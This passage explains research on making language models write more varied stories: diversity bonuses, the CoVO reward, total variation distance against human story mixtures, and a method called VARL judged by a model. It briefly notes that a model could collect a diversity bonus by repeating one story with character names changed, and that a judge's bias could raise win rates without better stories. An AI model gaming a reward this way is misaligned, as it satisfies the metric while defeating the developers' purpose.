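The size of the bonus sets the mixture. At 0.1 or below, comic stories disappear, and a very large bonus would push the mixture towards half and half, whatever the difference in quality. The developer also has to decide which differences between stories count towards the bonus. If character names count, a model could get part of the bonus by repeating one story with the names changed.

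Rewards for unlikely wording, such as CoVO, are less reliable. CoVO made a small Llama model's answers more varied, but it made Lange's headlines slightly more repetitive.

*Right in the Right Way* aims to match the mixture found in human writing rather than maximise variety. It compares a model's stories with human ones on features such as tone, using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares in each category. If 10% of human stories are ominous, a model that writes 94% ominous stories has a distance of 0.84 on that feature. A model that writes 50% ominous stories has a distance of 0.40, although its stories are more varied in tone than the human ones.

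The researchers trained models on Reddit writing prompts and rewarded them when a model judge rated their story above a human one. Supervised fine-tuning on human stories produced stories that resembled them superficially but lost coherence and got stuck in loops. Only the researchers' own method, VARL, which combines the reward with human examples, significantly raised the win rate while keeping the stories varied and close to the human mixture. Because the win rate depends on the model judge, a bias towards machine-like prose could raise it without making the stories better for readers.
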